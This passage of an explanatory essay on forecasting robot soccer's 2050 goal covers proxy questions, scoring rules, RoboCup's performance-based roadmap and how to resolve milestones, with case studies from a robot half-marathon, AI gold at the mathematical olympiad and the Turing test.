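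Suppose, for example, that there is a 20% chance that a national association whose team has won the World Cup will agree by 2040 to a match against humanoid robots. If the forecast for 2050 would rise to 41% with an agreement and fall to 6% without one, the current forecast should be the weighted average, 13%. That forecast has an expected Brier score of 0.13 × 0.87, or 0.113. Learning whether an association has agreed would reduce the expected score by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.35², or about 0.020, which is about a sixth of the expected error.

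The figures a and b are conditional forecasts, which a forecasting site can ask for directly. For example, it could ask whether the robots will meet the 2050 goal if an association agrees by 2040. If none agrees, the site cancels the question without scoring anyone. An agreement would raise the forecast partly because associations are more likely to agree once robots are good, so the 41% doesn't mean that persuading an association to sign tomorrow would triple the robots' chances.

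The Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees* describes how to find informative proxy questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of possible events that gives each branch a probability based on the events before it. The institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters (generalists with unusually good forecasting records) and produced 75 questions that bear on whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much each answer would change their minds. The questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting sites.

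That is a large difference, but it rests on what eight people thought would change their minds, and nobody can check their conditional forecasts against the outcome before 2100. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public series of ten questions based on the study, also has an end date in 2100. Similar interviews about the RoboCup goal would take little effort, and they should include soccer officials as well as roboticists.

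The numbers that are easiest to find may be poor measures of how far the robots have to go. In the RoboCup Humanoid Soccer League's *Results 2026* (2026), at least one team failed to score in 32 of the 56 Large Division matches (57%). Roughly half of professional human matches also end with at least one team on zero, so this figure could stay the same even if the robots improve enormously.

### Scoring each revision

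Forecasters can score proxy questions as they resolve. In 2050 they can also score every forecast they ever made for the main question, weighted by how long they held it. Suppose somebody gives 13% for ten years, 5% for the next ten and 1% for the last four, and the robots never win. The average score is

(10 × 0.13² + 10 × 0.05² + 4 × 0.01²) / 24 ≈ 0.008

which is about half the 0.017 of somebody who stays at 13% throughout. Such averages are fair only between people who forecast over the same period, since it is much easier to be right in 2049 than in 2029.

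A forecaster can also check for overreaction before 2050. If every revision is a sensible response to new evidence, the squared changes in a forecast that starts at p should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the question resolves. Starting from 13%, that is 0.113 over 24 years. Suppose someone jumps to 30% after an impressive video and returns to 13% after a disappointing tournament. Each move adds 0.17², or 0.029, so two such round trips add up to slightly more than the total expected for all 24 years. Luck could explain one year of large swings, but a forecaster who makes them repeatedly is probably overreacting to the news.

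### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring gives forecasters an immediate reward on a question that won't resolve for decades. The organisers divide them into two groups that can't communicate and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. If the other group's median is 12%, someone who predicted 15% scores (0.15 − 0.12)², or 0.0009, and the lowest score wins. If the other group's members are trying to be accurate, the best way to predict their median is to think hard about the real question.

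The weakness is that the two groups can agree and both be wrong. If everyone has seen the same exaggerated news story, a forecaster who knows better will get a worse score for being right. Someone who knew that an association was secretly negotiating a match would have to ignore that knowledge to score well. The method also fails if one group is all roboticists and the other all generalists, because a roboticist would then try to guess what generalists wrongly believe. Organisers should mix the two and divide them at random. A tournament the size of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on existential risks would have enough people for this. That one had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar.

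Reciprocal scores are best used to reward effort between proxy questions. They can't show whether the forecast is right.

### Why a distant market price can be wrong

A prediction market rewards traders for correcting a wrong price, but on a distant question the reward may be too small to motivate them. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the robots win costs 13 cents, and one that pays $1 if they don't costs 87 cents. A trader who thinks the robots have only a 3% chance can pay 87 cents now for an expected 97 cents at the end of 2050, a return of less than 0.5% a year. In a savings account at 4% interest, 87 cents would grow to about $2.23 by then.

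Optimists have a similar problem. Someone who gives the robots a 30% chance expects to turn 13 cents into 30, a return of about 3.5% a year, which is still below 4%. So if traders hold their contracts to the end, the price could stay at 13 cents whether they all believed the chance was 3% or all believed it was 30%.

The problem is less severe if the price moves a trader's way, because they can sell early, or if the market pays interest on stakes. It nearly disappears for proxy questions that resolve within a year, where a trader with the same 3% belief would earn about 11%. Metaculus avoids the problem because its forecasters don't stake money.

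### A roadmap without dates

RoboCup's Humanoid League also had difficulty with distant dates. In June 2019, five years after the league drew up its timetable, its technical committee proposed tying rule changes to how well the robots play instead of to fixed years. The league revised the draft in *Roadmap from 2020 to 2050* (2020) and again in *Roadmap from 2022 to 2050* (2022), but updated only the short-term plans.

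The committee gave three reasons. Critics had argued that a schedule couldn't anticipate research progress, because it comes through breakthroughs rather than at a steady pace. Some planned changes had also proved unrealistic. For example, the league was supposed to drop its smallest size class by 2020, but in 2019 that class still received more applications than the other two combined. Finally, the timetable had left out which research problems the missing skills depended on.

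Under the new method, the league would measure the robots during matches. Peak speed is the greatest distance a robot covers in five seconds, a period long enough that a single lunge doesn't inflate the result. Approach time is how long a robot takes to cover the last metre before a kick. Kick accuracy is the difference between the kick's intended target and where the ball went, so teams would have to share their robots' intended targets. The committee also wanted to measure how long a robot plays without human help, which it called the "Don't Mess Up Period".

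A rule would change once at least three teams reached the required level. For a larger field, robots have to be fast enough to cross the current one in 20 seconds and able to kick the ball half its length. For the tallest robots, starting from a field of 14 by 9 metres, the steps are:

| New field | Players per team | Peak speed needed | Kick needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 × 14 m | 3 | 0.7 m/s | 7 m |
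| 32 × 21 m | 4 | 1.05 m/s | 10.5 m |
| 43 × 32 m | 6 | 1.6 m/s | 16 m |
| 65 × 43 m | 8 | 2.15 m/s | 21.5 m |
| 105 × 70 m | 11 | 3.25 m/s | 32.5 m |

B-Human's robots meet the speed requirement for a 43-metre field if they can sustain their top speed of 2 m/s for five seconds. Two other teams would also have to meet it, and all three would need a 16-metre kick. Even the final speed requirement in the table is only about a third of a professional's sprinting speed, so robots that met every condition could play on a full-sized pitch but would still be much too slow to compete with the champions.

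Match length has similar conditions. Halves would increase from 10 to 15 minutes once robots averaged more than 5 minutes without help, and to 45 minutes once they averaged more than 15. Introducing the offside rule would require at least six players a side and accurate estimates of every player's position. The draft requires the error in these estimates to be larger than a fiftieth of the field's length, but the committee presumably meant smaller, which would be under 28 centimetres on a 14-metre field. The committee couldn't agree on a condition for moving outdoors, and the draft has none for playing against people.

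Teams and organisers also wanted more warning of rule changes. The committee proposed three notice periods:

- One year for changes with little effect on robot design or space, announced at least 8 months before the tournament.
- Two years for changes that require expensive hardware or a larger venue, announced at least 20 months before.
- Four years for changes that require a drastic redesign, announced at least 44 months before.

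Each period is four months shorter than its name because the committee needs that time after a tournament to write the rules.

### What the league loses without dates

The new method is better for running a competition. It avoids putting robots on a field they can't cross, and requiring three teams stops one exceptional team from forcing a change on everyone. It is worse for forecasting because it sets no dates. Anyone could see that the 2014 timetable was wrong about most of its targets, but the later roadmap would not be wrong even if no team ever reached 3.25 m/s.

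Forecasters can restore some dates. The table has five steps to a full-sized field, and each requires two years' notice. If the league measures robots only at its yearly tournament and takes one step at a time, the process will take at least ten years, so if it starts in 2027, regular matches on a full-sized field couldn't begin before 2037. Similarly, if a match in July 2050 needs a drastic redesign of the robots, the league would have to announce it by November 2046. Forecasters can also predict when three teams will reach each required speed, which keeps the league's flexible rules but produces a forecast that can be proved wrong.

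The method also depends on measurements that the league never collected routinely. According to the forum page *Project: Match visualization and analysis*, volunteers built a first version of the software and tried it on data from RoboCup 2019. The pandemic interrupted their work, and afterwards they didn't have time to continue. Gutsche (2023), in *Quantifying Player Performance in Simulated Humanoid Robot Soccer Games*, measured speed, kick distance and the robots' errors in estimating their own position, but only in the league's simulated matches, where the computer has the exact position of every object.

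Another RoboCup league, the Small Size League for wheeled robots, shows that regular measurement is possible. It decided to collect match statistics from 2020 to track its progress, although RoboCup SSL's *Match Statistics* lists gaps in the data. RoboCup told teams before the 2026 competition that the new Humanoid Soccer League planned "fitness tests" to benchmark its progress, but the league's official results don't include any. They do include a prize for a camera system that analyses matches, so the league may soon have the tools it lacked in 2019.

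The Humanoid Soccer League doesn't seem to have published a roadmap of its own yet. AIhub reported in January 2026 that the league was free to develop one. Later that month, RoboCup told teams that it might add a test of recognising the referee's gestures "to the roadmap", which suggests that work on one had begun. But in July, the league's website had no roadmap among its resources for teams, and in August the old Humanoid League's website still listed the 2022 draft.

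### Eight proxy questions

The questions below attach dates to the league's measurable conditions. The probabilities are illustrative, except the 55% for the shootout, which comes from Metaculus. Each pair in the last column averages to about 13% when weighted by the probabilities of yes and no. All deadlines are 31 December.

| Deadline | Resolves yes if | Source | Chance of yes | 2050 forecast after yes / no |
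|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Every Large Division knockout match at RoboCup 2027 is at least five a side | League match reports | 50% | 14% / 12% |
| 2030 | Robots from three teams each average 3.25 m/s over five seconds in official matches | Tracking data, or two independent measurements from video | 50% | 16% / 10% |
| 2030 | A humanoid team loses to an adult amateur club by at most three goals, or does better, over two 15-minute halves | Signed match report and uncut video | 40% | 19% / 9% |
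| 2033 | A RoboCup humanoid final has two halves of at least 30 minutes | Rule book and match report | 50% | 17% / 9% |
| 2034 | A humanoid wins a penalty shootout against a professional | Metaculus's resolution of its question | 55% | 16% / 9% |
| 2035 | Humanoids using only onboard sensors complete 80 of 100 passes over 20 metres | League test, or a paper with full video | 40% | 22% / 7% |
| 2038 | Humanoids beat an adult amateur club, eleven a side, on a full-sized pitch under the Laws of the Game | Referee's report and uncut video | 30% | 34% / 4% |
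| 2040 | The association of a past men's World Cup winner agrees in writing to play a humanoid team | Association's website | 20% | 41% / 6% |

By the formula above, the last question is about 200 times as informative as the first. The first is still worth asking because forecasters will get a score next year, and a panel that does badly on easy questions should be less confident about hard ones. The questions also overlap, since a team that can beat an amateur club can probably complete its passes. After one question resolves yes, the forecaster therefore has to re-estimate every remaining figure instead of adding up the changes.

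Most of these questions depend on someone publishing a record. The league's results page gives scores but not the number of players or the length of the halves, so a forecaster who wants to use the first question should ask the organisers now to add both.

### Updating on the eleven-a-side match

The eleven-a-side humanoid match in Incheon in July 2026 is a good example for working out how far one event should move the forecast. Suppose that the day before the match, a forecaster gave the 2050 goal a 12% chance of being met. The forecaster estimates that such a match in 2026 had a 55% chance of happening if robots will meet the goal and a 50% chance if they won't.

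The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.50, or 1.1. The prior odds are 0.12/0.88, or 0.136, so the new odds are

0.136 × 1.1 = 0.15

and the new probability is 0.15/1.15, or 13%. The match raises the forecast by one percentage point.

The two likelihoods are close because the match needed more robots and better coordination, not more athletic robots. The match surprised people, but that doesn't affect the forecast. If the chances had been 5.5% and 5%, the match would have been a much bigger surprise, and the ratio and the new forecast would still be the same.

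Regular league matches would be stronger evidence. Suppose every Large Division match in 2026 had been eleven a side. All 22 teams would have needed enough working robots for every match, on dates they didn't choose. If this had a 10% chance of happening if the goal will be met and a 4% chance if it won't, the likelihood ratio would be 2.5, and the forecast would rise from 12% to 25%.

The organisers of a demonstration can also cancel quietly if the robots aren't ready, so the public mostly sees the successes. Suppose a demonstration has a 30% chance of working if robots are on course for 2050 and a 20% chance if they aren't. A single attempt announced in advance has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. But if ten groups try and people hear only that at least one succeeded, the ratio is

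(1 − 0.7¹⁰) / (1 − 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 1.09

The success is then almost worthless as evidence. This is also a good reason for the league's requirement that three teams reach a standard.

The forecaster shouldn't count the same news twice. The 13% estimate for the 2050 goal already takes the 2026 season into account, so the update above shows how to reach about 13% and shouldn't be used to raise the estimate further. The second eleven-a-side demonstration, in Beijing, used the same kind of robot and one of the same teams, so its ratio should be very close to 1.

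### The log and the reviews

A log lets a successor see why the forecast changed. It should never include backdated entries, so a log that starts at the end of 2026 would open like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date | 31 December 2026 |
| Question | Model question for the 2050 goal, version 1 |
| Forecast | 13% (previous forecast: none) |
| Methods | Metaculus quartiles 18%, base rate 11%, multiplying the steps 10% |
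| Main guesses | Capable team 50%, champions agree 40%, robots win 50% |
| Evidence already counted | RoboCup 2026, including the eleven-a-side match (ratio 1.1) |
| Would raise it most | A World Cup-winning association agrees to play |
| Would lower it most | RoboCup replaces the goal with mixed teams of people and robots |
| Next review | September 2027 |

September suits the yearly review because RoboCup usually takes place in July, and in both 2025 and 2026 the World Humanoid Robot Games followed in August. The forecaster scores any proxy questions that have resolved, revises the probability and writes down the likelihood ratio for each important piece of news. Most years the probability should change by a percentage point or two, and leaving it unchanged is fine.

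A longer review should follow each men's World Cup, starting in 2030. Reviewers would replace resolved proxy questions, check that the resolver still exists and ask the new champions' association whether it would consider a match. From 2047 the reviews should be quarterly, because a match would take time to arrange. A few events should prompt an immediate review, such as an announced match, a public refusal by the champions or a serious injury to someone playing against robots.

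Such schedules are hard to keep. The Humanoid League's committee wanted to update the long-term part of its roadmap every year, but the 2022 draft still gives 2020 as the date of the next mandatory update. A yearly review is more likely to continue if it takes an hour rather than a week, and it should have a named person in charge and a deputy. The log also needs a copy in a public archive, because any forecasting site may be gone by 2050.

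## Judging whether the target was met on time

Under the model question, a panel of three has until 31 March 2051 to decide whether robots met the 2050 goal. The decision is easy if nobody played a match, but the panel will need a procedure if robots have just beaten a human team at a game close to soccer, because people often agree on what a machine did and still disagree on whether it met the milestone.

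### The resolver's procedure

1. Fix the text and the deadline. The resolver finds the archived version of the question that people were forecasting and puts it on record before looking at any evidence. The deadline applies to the event, so a match on 30 December 2050 counts even if the result isn't published until January.
2. Gather first-hand evidence. For a soccer match, this means the uncut video, the referee's report and the inspectors' measurements. News reports can help the resolver find evidence but can't replace it.
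3. Check each condition separately and mark it "met", "not met" or "not shown". A spectacular result on one condition can't make up for failing another.
4. Hear objections. The resolver publishes a draft verdict, allows a fixed period for written challenges and answers each one.
5. Publish the verdict with reasons, including the date of the event and any dissent. A resolver who can't apply the text at all should void the question, so that nobody gets a score.

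The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for high-school students, grades its papers in a similar way. Evan Chen, who graded at both olympiads, describes the process in *IMO 2024 and 2025*, published under the pseudonym vEnhance (2025). The graders write a marking scheme before they see any student's work. Each country's leader then argues for their own students, while the graders try to hold everyone to the same standard. If they can't agree, the jury decides, but no dispute reached the jury in 2024.

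Even experienced graders don't foresee everything. In 2025 vEnhance's group spent a long time debating how to mark a deduction that he thinks no student used, and it had no rule for several mistakes that students made. Anyone writing a 2050 question will have the same trouble, and should also say how to fill gaps in the rules, for example by giving words the meaning they had when the question opened.

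A resolver who checks conditions one at a time can be confident about each and still be unsure that all of them were met. Suppose a match has to satisfy eight conditions and the resolver is 95% sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the chance that all eight hold is 0.95⁸, or about 66%. The resolver therefore needs a standard of proof for the whole verdict and a rule for which side missing evidence counts against. In the model question, the organisers have to publish the evidence, so a missing measurement should count against the robots.

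The timetable is tight. For a match on 31 December 2050, the evidence is due by 30 January, which leaves the panel 60 days. It could publish a draft at the end of February and take objections until mid-March.

### A half-marathon instead of 5 kilometres

In its 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked when a two-legged robot would be able to beat the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets. Fortune (2026) reports that on 19 April 2026 a humanoid won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in less time than the human world record. That race was four times as long as the one in the survey, but this doesn't necessarily mean the milestone was met.

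At least four robots beat the human record of 57:20, and news reports make the two fastest easy to confuse. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026), a remote-controlled robot finished first in 48:19, but an autonomous one won the title in 50:26 because the scoring favoured autonomy. Honor, a Chinese phone maker, built both. Smithsonian calls the champion Lightning, whereas DW gives that name to the remote-controlled robot and calls the champion Shandian, Chinese for "lightning". A resolver who searched by name could credit the champion with the wrong time.

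To compare the results with a 5-kilometre race, one can assume an even pace:

5 km time = half-marathon time × 5 / 21.0975

The champion's time of 50:26 works out to an average of 11:57 per 5 kilometres, which is 52 seconds faster than the men's 5-kilometre road record of 12:49, set by Berihu Aregawi of Ethiopia in 2021. The result probably wasn't a fluke. Bell (2026), in *A humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing*, reports that the runners-up, also autonomous Honor robots, took 51 and 53 minutes. Even 53:59 would average 12:48 per 5 kilometres, one second faster than the record.

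| Condition | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot | All the leading robots were humanoids | Met |
| No remote control | The 50:26 robot steered itself, but a person controlled the 48:19 one | Met for 50:26 only |
| Fast enough over 5 km | 11:57 at the champion's average pace | Met by calculation |
| Same robot throughout | No pit record in the news reports | Not shown |
| City streets | A rehearsed course in Beijing's Yizhuang district, with a separate lane for robots | Met, if a closed course counts |
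| Race against the fastest people | The fastest man that day took 1:07:47 | Not met |

Shine's *Ready, set, robot! Beijing hosts world's first humanoid half marathon* reports that organisers let teams change batteries during the 2025 race. A resolver should ask the organisers whether the 2026 champion changed batteries and whether teams could replace an entire robot. A new battery would hardly matter to a claim about a 12-minute run, but a replacement robot would mean that no single machine had run the whole distance.

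The champion also crashed into a barricade and fell, and its handlers had to stand it up again. This happened near the end, so it isn't a strong reason to doubt that the robot could run 5 kilometres unaided.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects more broadly. In Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026), he calls the race a "stupid publicity stunt" because support crews followed the robots around a course the robots already had on a map. Alan Fern of Oregon State University replies, in effect, that following a known route still counts as autonomy for that task. Fern's view fits the milestone better, because people also run road races on closed, marked courses and the survey item doesn't require the robot to cope with a crowd. Brooks is right that the result is little evidence of whether robots could cope with one.

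Whether the milestone has been met depends on whether it requires an actual race or only the ability to run one. No robot has raced the fastest people over 5 kilometres, so a forecasting question that required the race would still be open. But the survey counted a task as feasible if a leading laboratory could do it within a year of choosing to. By that definition the milestone has been met, unless a robot was swapped for another, which has not been ruled out.

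Under this definition, a milestone can also be met before the available evidence shows it. Honor had such a robot by April 2026, so it was already true in April 2025 that a laboratory could produce one within a year. But the fastest robot at that time took 2 hours and 40 minutes to run a half-marathon, and only 6 of 21 entrants finished, so a resolver would almost certainly have ruled incorrectly that the milestone had not been met.

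### Gold at the mathematical olympiad

In 2021, AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky forecast whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* gives his probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%.

Yudkowsky first gave his figure for the IMO Grand Challenge, a contest for AI systems. He then noticed that it required developers to open-source their systems before the olympiad began. He called this a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and said his forecast was for the technical ability to exist by the end of 2025. The Grand Challenge also required proofs in a formal language that a computer can check.

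In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced a score of 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Both had solved the same five of the six problems, with proofs in ordinary language. According to *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold* (2025), the olympiad's own graders marked Google's proofs, and its president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the score. OpenAI had three former medallists mark its proofs and announced its result before Google did. Critics accused OpenAI of upstaging the students, while OpenAI said it had waited until after the closing ceremony, as an IMO board member had asked. A resolver could ignore this dispute because the bet needed only one AI to succeed and independent graders had marked Google's proofs.

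Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, raised a more serious problem, which is that a team of students would do much better if they could work together, submit only their best answer to each problem, or withdraw quietly after a bad day. He declined to comment on AI results whose methods the companies hadn't disclosed in advance. Google's model had explored several solutions in parallel, and its developers had given it worked solutions to other problems and some general hints. These are good reasons not to compare the model directly with a student, but they don't change the verdict, because Christiano and Yudkowsky had limited the time, not the computing power or the hints.

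Before the result, Christiano wrote in a comment on Mantic's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* that he hoped the bet would be decided by whether an AI built before the olympiad was "able to get a gold". A market on the forecasting site Manifold later resolved yes, with Christiano's agreement.

People who bet elsewhere on nearly the same headline could have got the opposite result, and a trader who correctly predicted how well AI would do at the mathematics could have lost money by not reading the rules. Struct shows a market with about $1 million in trades on whether any AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Its resolution sources were the IMO Grand Challenge and another contest with its own conditions, the AI Mathematical Olympiad. The last trades put "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* also relied on the Grand Challenge's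 committee and on XTX Markets, the trading firm that funds the other contest.

The choice of criteria also decides who was the better forecaster:

| | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 8% | 0.85 | 0.006 |
| Yudkowsky, 16% | 0.71 | 0.026 |

Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of the four olympiads. To avoid an argument later, he wrote a rule for identifying that problem. It would normally be problem 6, but it would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. In 2024, a Google system solved problem 6, which very few students solved. But problem 6 was algebra that year and problem 3 was combinatorics, so problem 3 counted as the hardest, and the system hadn't solved it. In 2025, the hardest problem was problem 6, and neither company's system solved it.

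A correct verdict can still be weak evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five International Mathematical Olympiad problems AI solved were no harder than ones it could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Forecasters should consider this when they update their forecasts, but a resolver should ignore it when judging whether the target was met.

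### Did Eugene Goostman pass the Turing test?

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer program and tries to tell which is which. In June 2014 the University of Reading announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had become the first to pass, at an event the university had organised. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Odesa, which could explain its poor English and gaps in knowledge. After five-minute conversations, 10 of the 30 judges (33%) took it for a human.

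The university based its 30% pass mark on a 1950 paper by the computing pioneer Alan Turing. In it, Turing forecast that in about 50 years, an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the program after five minutes. He didn't say that a program reaching this level would have passed. If his forecast is treated as a dated milestone, it was due in about 2000, so Eugene Goostman was about 14 years late.

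Thirty judges are also too few to show that the program had reached the level Turing described. A program that fools 25% of judges in the long run has about a 20% chance of fooling at least 10 out of 30.

Later controlled experiments show how low the pass mark was. Judges talked to a person and a program side by side, for five minutes each, then had to choose which was human. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, as the human 23% of the time, only seven percentage points below Reading's pass mark. By 2025, they picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when researchers had told it to play a particular kind of person, and 36% of the time without that instruction. The formats differed from Reading's, so the percentages are only roughly comparable.

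In 2014 the chatbot Eugene Goostman fooled at least 30% of the judges at one event, as the University of Reading announced. But a forecast question that only said "pass the Turing test" should have been voided that year, because there was no agreed test. Reading's announcement could not settle the question, because the university had also organised the contest and chosen the pass mark.

A 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor is a better model because the two men agreed on detailed rules. Kurzweil bet that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges each interview a program and three people, spending two hours with each. The program has to convince at least two judges and be ranked at least as human as two of the three people. Barnett (2020) turned the bet into a Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing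 Test*. In an October 2025 copy, the forecast stood at 85%, with 525 forecasters. GPT-4.5's result doesn't settle the bet, because its conversations lasted five minutes rather than two hours.

### A question that depends on a discontinued prize

Metaculus's question on "weakly general AI", described earlier, combines a Turing test with a language test, the mathematics SAT and a video game. It opened under a more ambitious title, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. The early criteria specify a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize", a score of at least 90% on the language test, and exploration of all 24 rooms of the game within 100 hours of play.

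The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest for chat programs. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* describes the format of the 2018 final. Each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and a program won silver if it fooled half the judges. In 2019 the organisers switched to a format without judges, and then stopped holding the contest.

Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) opened on 24 September 2021 and closed on 27 October, after five people had made forecasts. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous because the prize had ended. The question on weakly general AI could continue, since it requires only a test of the same type as the Loebner Prize, which somebody else could run.

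But the resolver then has to decide what "the same type" means, and the original format was quite noisy. A program that no judge could tell from a person would fool each judge half the time. Its chance of fooling at least two out of four is

1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16 ≈ 69%

so a perfect program would miss the silver medal almost a third of the time. The Metaculus criteria also require it to pass "reliably". If that meant winning three contests in a row, a perfect program would manage it only 32% of the time. A test with 100 judges and a threshold of 40 would be much fairer, because a perfect program would pass about 98% of the time.

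The SAT condition has also become hard to verify. OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, well above the 600 that the question's author gives as the 75th percentile. But the condition also requires that the system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. That limit was sensible before developers trained models on much of the public web, but now hardly any developer could show that its model meets it, however good the model is at mathematics.

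If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A "confident credible statement" from the developers can also be enough to resolve the question, which gives a company with a commercial interest a large say in the outcome. The Metaculus question was still open in July 2026, when forecasters' median date was August 2028.

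The verdict for now should be "not shown". Separate systems may well have met most of the conditions, but the question requires one system to meet all four, and nobody has much reason to organise that exact combination of tests. Loosening the old criteria would be unfair to people who forecast under them. It would be better to open a new question with a test that somebody has agreed to run. Metaculus has already had trouble with a looser version. *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* attracted 791 forecasters, who put the chance at 60%, and a December 2024 copy of the page shows the question closed and waiting for a resolver.

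### Protecting the 2050 question

The faults in these cases could all recur with robot soccer:

| Fault | Earlier case | How it could happen by 2050 | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| An interested party announces success | Reading and Eugene Goostman | RoboCup or a robot maker declares victory on the night | Only the panel's verdict counts |
| The judging body disappears | Loebner Prize | RoboCup, FIFA or the forecasting site closes | Named replacements for all three |
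| People mistake a nearby feat for the stated one | Half-marathon for a 5 km race | Robots beat a club side or win a short game | Separate findings on each condition |
| Rules change midway | Loebner Prize dropping its judges | Soccer's rule-makers create exceptions for robots | Exceptions made only for robots don't count |
| The ability exists but the event never happens | Racing the fastest people over 5 km | The champions won't play | A companion question about winning if there is a match |

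The model question already has some of these protections, but it needs three changes before it opens. If RoboCup or FIFA disappears, the platform hosting the question fills the empty seat, but the question has no provision for the platform disappearing too. A national academy of sciences could be the final backup.

The panel is also less independent than it looks. RoboCup wants its project to succeed, FIFA could earn a lot from a successful match, and together they choose the third member. A safer rule would have a body with no stake in the match, such as the Court of Arbitration for Sport, choose that person.

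The question uses the Laws of the Game in force on the day of the match. If soccer's rule-makers decided in 2049 that robots could have unlimited substitutes, the match would comply with the Laws but would no longer be the contest people had forecast. Adding a sentence to the question that excludes any rule change applying only to robots would fix this.

### Four possible outcomes in 2050

If the champions refuse to play, the model question explicitly resolves to no. The strongest objection is that this gives the champions a veto over a test of the robots' ability. If robots had beaten the World Cup runners-up 5–0 that spring, nobody would seriously doubt that they could beat the champions, yet forecasters who had predicted such good robots would be marked wrong because a soccer association had refused a match. Simon and Newell's chess forecast included an exception in case the rules kept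 computers out.

The objection is fair, but RoboCup's goal is to win a match, and it makes no exception for a match that is never played. Forecasters also knew this might happen and could lower their probabilities to allow for it. A resolver who ruled yes would reward those who had ignored the risk. The companion question wouldn't help, because it also goes unscored without a match. Forecasters who care about the robots' ability should therefore also forecast matches against weaker teams.

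Robots might instead beat a team of retired professionals. That would also count as a no, because at least eight of the champions' starters must have played a competitive international for the team in the previous 24 months. This verdict is hardest to defend if the retired players won the 2046 final, since RoboCup's goal names "the winner of the most recent World Cup". But the winner is a country, and by 2050 it will have a newer and probably faster team. If the 2046 side could stand in for that team, organisers could wait until the opponents were old enough to beat. A win over the retired players would still be a good reason to raise forecasts for later dates.

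If the robots first beat the full champions in 2051, they have missed the target, because forecasters gave their probabilities for 2050 and the deadline shouldn't move whenever success is close. RoboCup could reasonably disagree, since most people would accept July 2051 as "the middle of the 21st century" and a delay of seven months is tiny compared with a project of more than 50 years. The panel might even have to announce in March 2051 that the target was missed, while the teams were preparing for the match.

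The real unfairness is in scoring people on a single date. Suppose two forecasters gave these probabilities of a win by the end of each year, and the robots win in 2051:

| | 2040 | 2050 | 2060 | 2070 | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 5% | 40% | 70% | 85% | 0.07 |
| Sceptic | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 0.43 |
| Outcome | No | No | Yes | Yes | |

On the 2050 question alone, the sceptic scores better than the optimist (0.0004 against 0.16, where lower is better), although the optimist predicted much more accurately when robots would win. Asking about several deadlines corrects this without relaxing any of them.

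The hardest win to judge would be one by robots that simply outran everyone. The model question limits robots to 45 km/h, or 47.25 km/h with the allowance for measurement error. Tiangong Ultra averaged 41.7 km/h in its 100-metre record. Usain Bolt's top speed in his record race was about 19% higher than his average, because a sprinter needs time to accelerate. If the same was true of the robot, it reached almost 50 km/h and would already be over the limit.

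If a robot exceeded the speed limit in the match or in testing, the target would be judged not met. Engineers could avoid this by limiting the robot's speed in software, since the rule covers only how fast it actually runs, even if its motors could make it run faster.

The case against ruling no is stronger here than for the other three outcomes. Neither RoboCup's goal nor the Laws of the Game sets a speed limit. If the champions had known how fast the robots were and agreed to play anyway, it would be strange for a forecasting panel to object on their behalf. RoboCup would announce that it had met its goal, and it would have a good claim under the official wording. The panel should still rule no, because the speed limit was in the text from the start and will have led some forecasters to give a lower probability. But it should also publish a finding on whether the robots met every other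 condition, so that anyone who had forecast the official goal could score that forecast too.
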